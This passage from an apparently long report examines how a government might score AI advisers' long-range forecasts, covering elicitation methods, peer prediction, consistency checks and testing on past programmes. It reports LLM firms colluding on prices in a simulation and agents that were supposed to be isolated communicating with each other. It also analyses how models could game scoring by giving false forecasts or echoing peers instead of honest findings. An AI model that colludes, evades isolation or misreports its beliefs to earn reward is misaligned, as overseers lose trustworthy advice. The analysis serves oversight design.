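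The method was nearly as accurate as training on correct answers, reaching 77.0% compared with 78.1% at checking mathematics and 90.9% compared with 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. It reached 68.0% at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, while training on human labels gave 65.5%. The researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using the model's own labels and the other using human labels. The two did equally well on average, but the first was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

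The method also has an uninformative solution, which is to give every statement the same label so that each label is easy to predict. On the helpfulness task, this happened almost every time the researchers removed the penalty for contradictions. Labels can also be consistent but express the wrong concept. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which poem in each pair was better. Its choices matched the invented preference no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of its concept of a good poem.

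*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a kind of prior to explain why labels that come only from the model are so often correct. The model learned from a huge amount of text which claims tend to go together, so the method draws on evidence that people supplied earlier. This suggests that the method should do well where that text is mostly reliable and badly where it repeats a common mistake.

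Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind on harder data, using a substitute for Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. In one test, they presented two solutions to a mathematics problem and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. In another, they asked whether public statements by politicians and others were accurate, using statements that also differed in political leaning. The methods tended to find whichever feature stood out most to the model, which for the public statements was political leaning rather than accuracy. They also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, or when some of the questions had no definite answer. Combining several methods helped only partly.

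### Coordination between agents

Models may also come to coordinate their answers, as the players in the trick-or-treat experiment did. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put models in charge of four competing firms in a simulated market. Each model set a price in each of 200 rounds and could see all four firms' prices from the previous 20. It was told to maximise long-run profit and couldn't communicate with the others.

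When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. Firms using Gemini captured 72% and those using DeepSeek 24%. Firms using GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing the models didn't reliably reduce collusion, as only markets with one firm using each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The four models were their developers' cheapest, with reasoning set to the minimum.

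A government therefore can't assume that buying advisers from different companies will stop them from settling on a profitable pattern of false reports. It has one advantage over a market regulator, because firms have to see prices but advisers don't have to see one another's reports or scores. But keeping agents apart can be difficult. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating.

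## Scoring AI strategic judgments whose outcomes are years away

Suppose in 2026 the government asks five AI systems and 15 human specialists whether to fund the ten-year vaccination programme and whether to open its first clinics in cities or in rural areas. One AI system replies with four pages of argument and recommends rural areas. No formula can score that reply as it stands, so the government has to break it into questions with definite answers.

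### Turning advice into questions

| Part of the advice | What the government asks | When it can score the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Cities first or rural areas first? | Never |
| Forecasts under each option | What is the chance of meeting the 2036 goal if cities come first, and if rural areas do? | 2036, but only for the plan it adopts |
| Early indicators | Will the pilot districts reach their coverage target by 2028? Will the legislature renew the funding by 2029? | 2028 and 2029 |
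| Predictions of others' answers | What will the panel's median forecast be? | 2026 |

The government wants the recommendation most, but it can only check whether the recommendation follows from the forecasts. If a system gives the programme a 60% chance of success starting in rural areas and 40% starting in cities, it should recommend starting in rural areas. If it recommends cities, it must be giving weight to something else, such as cost, and the government can ask what that is.

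An AI could learn to exploit the forecasts under each option, because only those for the adopted plan get scored. If a developer trains a model on these scores, the model may do better by giving a false forecast of 10% for rural areas. The government will then choose cities, where early results are easier to predict, and nobody will ever score the 10% forecast. The government can reduce this problem by trying both plans in pilot districts, assigning each district a plan by lot, and scoring the early forecasts for both plans.

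### Which conditions hold

A proper score for an early indicator doesn't depend on what anyone else reports. The methods that use other advisers' reports depend on some of these conditions:

| Condition | Methods that rely on it | Does this panel meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is independent, given the outcome | Self-resolving markets, and any way of combining reports that counts each one separately | Poorly, because the models learned from much the same text |
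| Advisers share a prior | Original peer prediction, the truth serum, self-resolving markets | Nobody knows |
| Advisers don't coordinate | All of them | Partly |
| Advisers judge many similar tasks | Multi-task payments | Only if enough similar programmes exist |
| The reference panel knows at least as much as the adviser | Reciprocal and proxy scoring | Doubtful for the best AI systems |

Some of these conditions are easier to arrange with AI advisers than with people. The government can ask a fresh copy of a model the same question before and after showing it the programme's files. Witkowski and Parkes's before-and-after method requires this, though it would reward only information from the files, not knowledge from training.

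The government can also create some independence by giving each system a different part of the files. If two systems then agree, at least they aren't both repeating the same pilot study. Each system will forecast less accurately with only part of the evidence, so the government would ask for final forecasts after showing every system all the files. The systems could still agree because of training text they have in common.

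Running the systems in separate conversations, where they share no memory and can't see the scores, makes it harder for them to coordinate, but copies of one model can still fall back on the same rule of thumb. Even with these precautions, multi-task payments can't work if the government has only one programme to decide on.

A well-informed reference panel becomes harder to find as AI improves, and the score gives a system no credit for knowing things the panel doesn't.

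### When one AI finds what everyone else missed

Suppose one AI system notices a clause in the programme's founding statute that ends the programme's legal authority in 2031. The other four systems and all 15 specialists miss it. They put the chance of success at 80%, while the system that found the clause puts it at 30%, which is the right reading of the evidence. For methods that need a yes-or-no answer, that system answers "no" and everyone else answers "yes".

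The scales in this table differ, so the comparison to make is between the two figures in each row.

| Method | If the system reports what it found | If it repeats the others' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome in 2036 (1 minus the Brier score, expected) | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Reciprocal scoring against the specialists' median (1 minus the squared distance) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Agreement on the same task minus agreement on different tasks | −0.50 | +0.50 |
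| Truth serum (information score) | −0.66 | +0.10 |
| Self-resolving market that returns to 80% | −0.53 | 0 |

The honest report scores better only in 2036, by 0.25 points, which is the squared distance between 30% and 80%. Reciprocal scoring takes away the same amount, and the system's loss from reporting a discovery grows with how much that discovery should change the forecast.

The multi-task payment averages over many programmes, but a system that regularly has better evidence than its peers can still earn more by agreeing with them than by reporting honestly. Suppose that on nine programmes in ten it has ordinary evidence and earns the usual 0.18, and that on the tenth it has conclusive evidence that the others are all wrong. It averages 0.11 if it always reports honestly and 0.21 if it agrees with the others on the tenth.

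Qiu and colleagues' method scores the whole written answer, which gives the system another way to earn points. They note that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where other people will go wrong. Suppose the expert model starts with a 50% estimate that a peer will answer "favourable", and the peer does. If the system answers only "unfavourable", the expert might lower its estimate to 32%, and the system would score −0.45. If the system adds that other advisers will probably rely on an encouraging pilot study and overlook the clause, the expert might raise its estimate to 90%, and the system would score +0.59. The gain comes from the remark about the pilot study, so a system that made the same remark without ever mentioning the clause would score at least as well.

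The truth serum figures assume that the other advisers each expected 10% of the panel to say "no". One vote in 20 is 5%, so "no" is less common than predicted. With those predictions, the method starts to help when at least three of the 20 find the clause. If six do, and predict the split correctly, each earns +0.77 and the other 14 each lose 0.18. If only one adviser said "no" and the other advisers had each predicted 2%, it would earn +0.87 whether it had found the clause or misread the question. The truth serum therefore helps when several advisers have found something and the rest don't realise how many.

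In a self-resolving market, the system's score depends on what later forecasters do. If they see only that someone has moved the forecast to 30%, they may move it back. If the system also cites the clause, and they look it up and stay at 30%, the system earns 0.58 points. Its score is zero if the last forecast is about 56%. So a market with published reasons can reward a lone discovery if other people can confirm it quickly, as they can with a clause in a statute but not with a well-founded suspicion about how the public will react to a side effect in 2033.

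If the government asks the system for both its own estimate and a prediction of the panel's, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants to do, the system can report 30% and still predict the panel's 80% exactly. That would suggest it understood the question, since a system that had misunderstood it would probably expect others to answer as it did. But a system that rejected the usual view for bad reasons could predict that view just as well, so this pattern is a reason to read the system's argument but doesn't show that the argument is right.

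### When all the models share a mistake

Now suppose all five AI systems have picked up a false claim that programmes like this nearly always succeed, so they give it an 80% chance of success when the evidence supports 30%.

None of the four methods takes points away from models for giving the same answer. Reciprocal scoring gives each of them a perfect 1.00 if the government scores them against one another. The multi-task payment gives them up to 0.50 a programme if they make the same mistakes across many programmes, as it does with any shared cue. The truth serum gives them zero if they all correctly predict that they will agree, because their answer is then exactly as common as predicted. In a self-resolving market that opens at 50%, the first model to report 80% scores 0.19 and the rest score zero.

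A human panel that doesn't share the mistake would expose the disagreement. If the specialists' median is 30%, reciprocal scoring against it gives each model 0.75. The system that found the clause also received 0.75, so the government can't tell from the score alone whether an AI knows more than the panel or has made a mistake that the panel avoided.

Early indicators can distinguish general overconfidence from a mistake about a particular clause, because general overconfidence shows up quickly. If the models give each of several early targets a 95% chance and only 60% of such targets are met, their average Brier score will be about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. A mistake about a clause that takes effect in 2031 won't show up in the 2028 scores unless one of the early questions asks whether the legislature will extend the authority.

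### How AI judgment compares with human judgment

Near-term forecasting records suggest that human panels have lost most of their advantage. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best AI forecasting bots on questions from May to August 2026. As a team, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government's choice of systems matters a great deal.

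The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the institute's own benchmark. But accuracy on that benchmark doesn't show that a model has evidence of its own. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A model can therefore get a good score by repeating a price that reflects other people's research. There may be no such price for a new programme's result in 2036.

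These results come from questions that resolve within months. Choosing a strategy also requires judging which plan is better before anyone has tried it, and even the closest test of that judgment has no outcomes to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgments they were strongly confident in. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points out of five above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

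The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models all scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which are closer to a government's choice between two plans for one programme. The models seem to have given too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals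 also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

*TASTE* is a form of proxy scoring, so a model loses points for disagreeing with the researchers even if it is right. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the researchers or the models had reached a considered opinion.

Scoring by results can lead to very different conclusions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from them on eight AI research problems, with a separate coding agent carrying out the experiments. It compared the models with 24 human experts, using the best attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result with less than half as much computing power, though the estimate is very uncertain (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval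 from 1.15 to 4.37).

The two tests used different models and tasks, so the contrast between them doesn't prove that models judge proposals better than *TASTE* indicates. In *TasteVal*, a model could also see how one experiment turned out before designing the next, but the government has to choose between cities and rural areas without that feedback. Still, *TasteVal* shows that a model can outperform experts at research decisions, and when it does, rewarding it for agreeing with them would be a mistake.

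### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A government can look for mistakes without an outcome or a panel by asking one model several related questions in separate conversations. If the model gives the programme an 80% chance of success in one conversation and a 35% chance of failure in another, at least one answer is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure such contradictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The trader can replace a forecast p with another forecast, p′, and receives ln(p′ ÷ p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't. Here the best choice is to move success to about 73% and failure to about 27%, which earns 0.029 points whatever happens. For two opposite statements with stated probabilities a and b, the guaranteed profit is

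−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The score is zero only if a and b add up to 100%. The researchers count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A model gets about 0.01 if it gives two opposite statements probabilities of 50% and 60%.

They use ten kinds of check, several of which suit strategic advice. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that the government will put rural areas first, and gives the programme a 60% chance of success if it does and 40% if it doesn't. Its overall forecast of success should then be 54%. The same arithmetic tests whether its current forecast is consistent with its forecasts after an early success and after an early failure.

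The researchers compared consistency with accuracy on questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. More consistent forecasters had better Brier scores on average. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were weak indicators of accuracy. This may be partly because a model that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks.

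This correlation is across different forecasters, and a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so making one model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions between related answers. The adjusted forecasts passed the checks used to adjust them, but did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. A developer who trained a model on consistency could expect the same problem.

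These checks don't penalize the system that found the clause, because they don't compare its judgments with anyone else's. But models that share a false belief can also pass every check if their forecasts all follow from it. The researchers have published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028, which will show whether the relation between check results and accuracy holds over several years.

### A combined scheme

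Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for scoring unverifiable reports and concludes that it is too early to recommend them for science, policy or business. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak, mainly because the mechanisms are so complicated. Researchers struggle to explain the formulas to participants, and people who don't understand how their reports affect their pay have no reason to change what they report.

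This explanation applies less to AI. Training makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the model can explain the formula, and researchers can repeat experiments far more cheaply with models than with people. These are reasons to expect better evidence, but little exists so far. A model that understands the formula may also be better at exploiting it. The case for using peer scores now is therefore strongest where a misleading score would do limited damage, such as when a government uses them to decide what to investigate.

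Rewarding an AI system for matching a panel's median would be risky, because the system could score better by reporting something other than what it believes. Suppose it gives an event a 30% probability, expects the panel's median to be 80%, and earns points both for matching the median and for accuracy in 2036. If the two have equal weight, its best report is 55%. To bring that report within one percentage point of its belief, accuracy needs 49 times as much weight as matching. If the government checks only a tenth of judgments in 2036, the points for accuracy must be 490 times as large.

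A more cautious scheme would work like this:

1. In 2026 each adviser answers alone, giving its forecasts, its reasons and its predictions of the others' answers. The government keeps a dated record.
2. The government calculates peer scores and consistency scores but doesn't pay anyone or train any model on them. Its staff investigate the judgments that stand out, along with a random sample of those on which everyone agreed.
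3. From 2027 to 2030 it scores the early indicators by the Brier rule and gives more weight to advisers who forecast them well.
4. It draws lots in 2026 to choose which judgments it will score in 2036, whatever happens in the meantime.

The system that found the clause gets a low peer score under this scheme, so a government lawyer reads its reasons, opens the statute and confirms them within an hour, without waiting for the outcome. The legislature's decision on whether to extend the authority then becomes an early indicator for 2029. A mistake that every adviser shares is harder to catch because no judgment stands out, so the staff also need to examine some unanimous judgments.

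Early indicators should, where possible, depend on records rather than on someone's opinion. One 2030 question in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament instead depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a similar division for a worldwide forecasting platform. The platform would reward forecasts for matching the facts where these are available. It would score forecasts of distant outcomes using early indicators and peer prediction, and label those scores provisional. It would also share the reward for a successful forecast with earlier forecasts that influenced it. Zhang and colleagues warn that this must not reward copied errors. They have not tested the proposal.

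### Testing the scheme on past decisions

The government could test such a scheme before 2036 by asking AI systems to judge past programmes and comparing the scores with results that the systems can't have seen.

Choosing the programmes is difficult. Suppose a programme began in 2016 and published its results in late 2026, after a model's training data ended. The training data wouldn't contain the results, but it might contain nine years of news about the programme's progress. Showing the model only documents from 2016 doesn't remove what it learned in training, so the test would measure a forecast over months instead of ten years. Paleka and colleagues add that developers don't always say clearly what their training data contains.

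Programmes with unpublished progress and results are more suitable, and governments, charities and companies have many of these in their files. A developer could also train a model only on text from before 2016, but it would probably be much weaker than the models the government wants to test. The sample should include every programme on a register, because abandoned programmes may leave fewer records and omitting them would favour optimists. Randomised trials are especially useful because they show what happened under both options.

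For each programme, the AI systems and a human panel would give the same four kinds of answer as for the vaccination programme. The researchers would calculate all the scores before looking at the programmes' results, then see which scores had identified the most accurate advisers. The government would have reason to weight advisers by peer score only if doing so produced more accurate forecasts than a plain average of everyone's.

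The researchers can also create both hard cases themselves. On some programmes they would give one system a decisive page that the others lack, and on others they would give every system the same misleading study. They could then count how often the staff who investigate unusual answers find the page, and how often anyone notices that the study is misleading. To test peer scores as an incentive as well as a measurement, they would train one copy of a model on them, leave another copy without that training, and compare the two on the unpublished results.

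Such a test needs many programmes. If 80% is the right forecast each time, it takes about 256 independent programmes for the expected lead of a system that forecasts 80% over one that forecasts 70% to reach twice its standard error. Finding a large error that all the models share takes far fewer. If they all give 80% for each of 20 independent programmes and only six succeed, bad luck is not a credible explanation, because a result that poor would have a probability of about 2 in a million if 80% were right.

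### What a score in 2036 is worth

By 2036 developers will have replaced the models that gave advice in 2026. Paleka and colleagues could not test forecasting systems from another 2024 paper because providers had already withdrawn the interfaces those systems needed. A score given to the 2026 advice in 2036 will also be weak evidence about a successor with different training.

The government could promise the payment to the developer instead. A company that expects to still be in business in 2036 would then have some reason to build models that give good long-term advice. But it will discount a payment that far away, and it may decide that customers choose models based on this year's benchmarks. A good score in 2036 would also be evidence of how good the developer's methods were in 2026, and those methods may have changed completely by then.

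The late results are more useful for judging the scoring methods. If the government has kept the 2026 answers, it can see whether the advisers with good peer scores, consistent forecasts or accurate early indicators were also right about 2036. A random sample of 20 programmes would be too small to rank the advisers reliably, but it could reveal a large shared error that every peer score had missed. Researchers would still have to check whether the same patterns hold for the models of 2036, which may be better at predicting one another.

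Some of the evidence won't depend on the models. The records will show how often programmes that reached their two-year coverage target went on to meet their ten-year goal. The government can use that figure when it scores the early indicators for its next programme, whichever systems are advising it by then.
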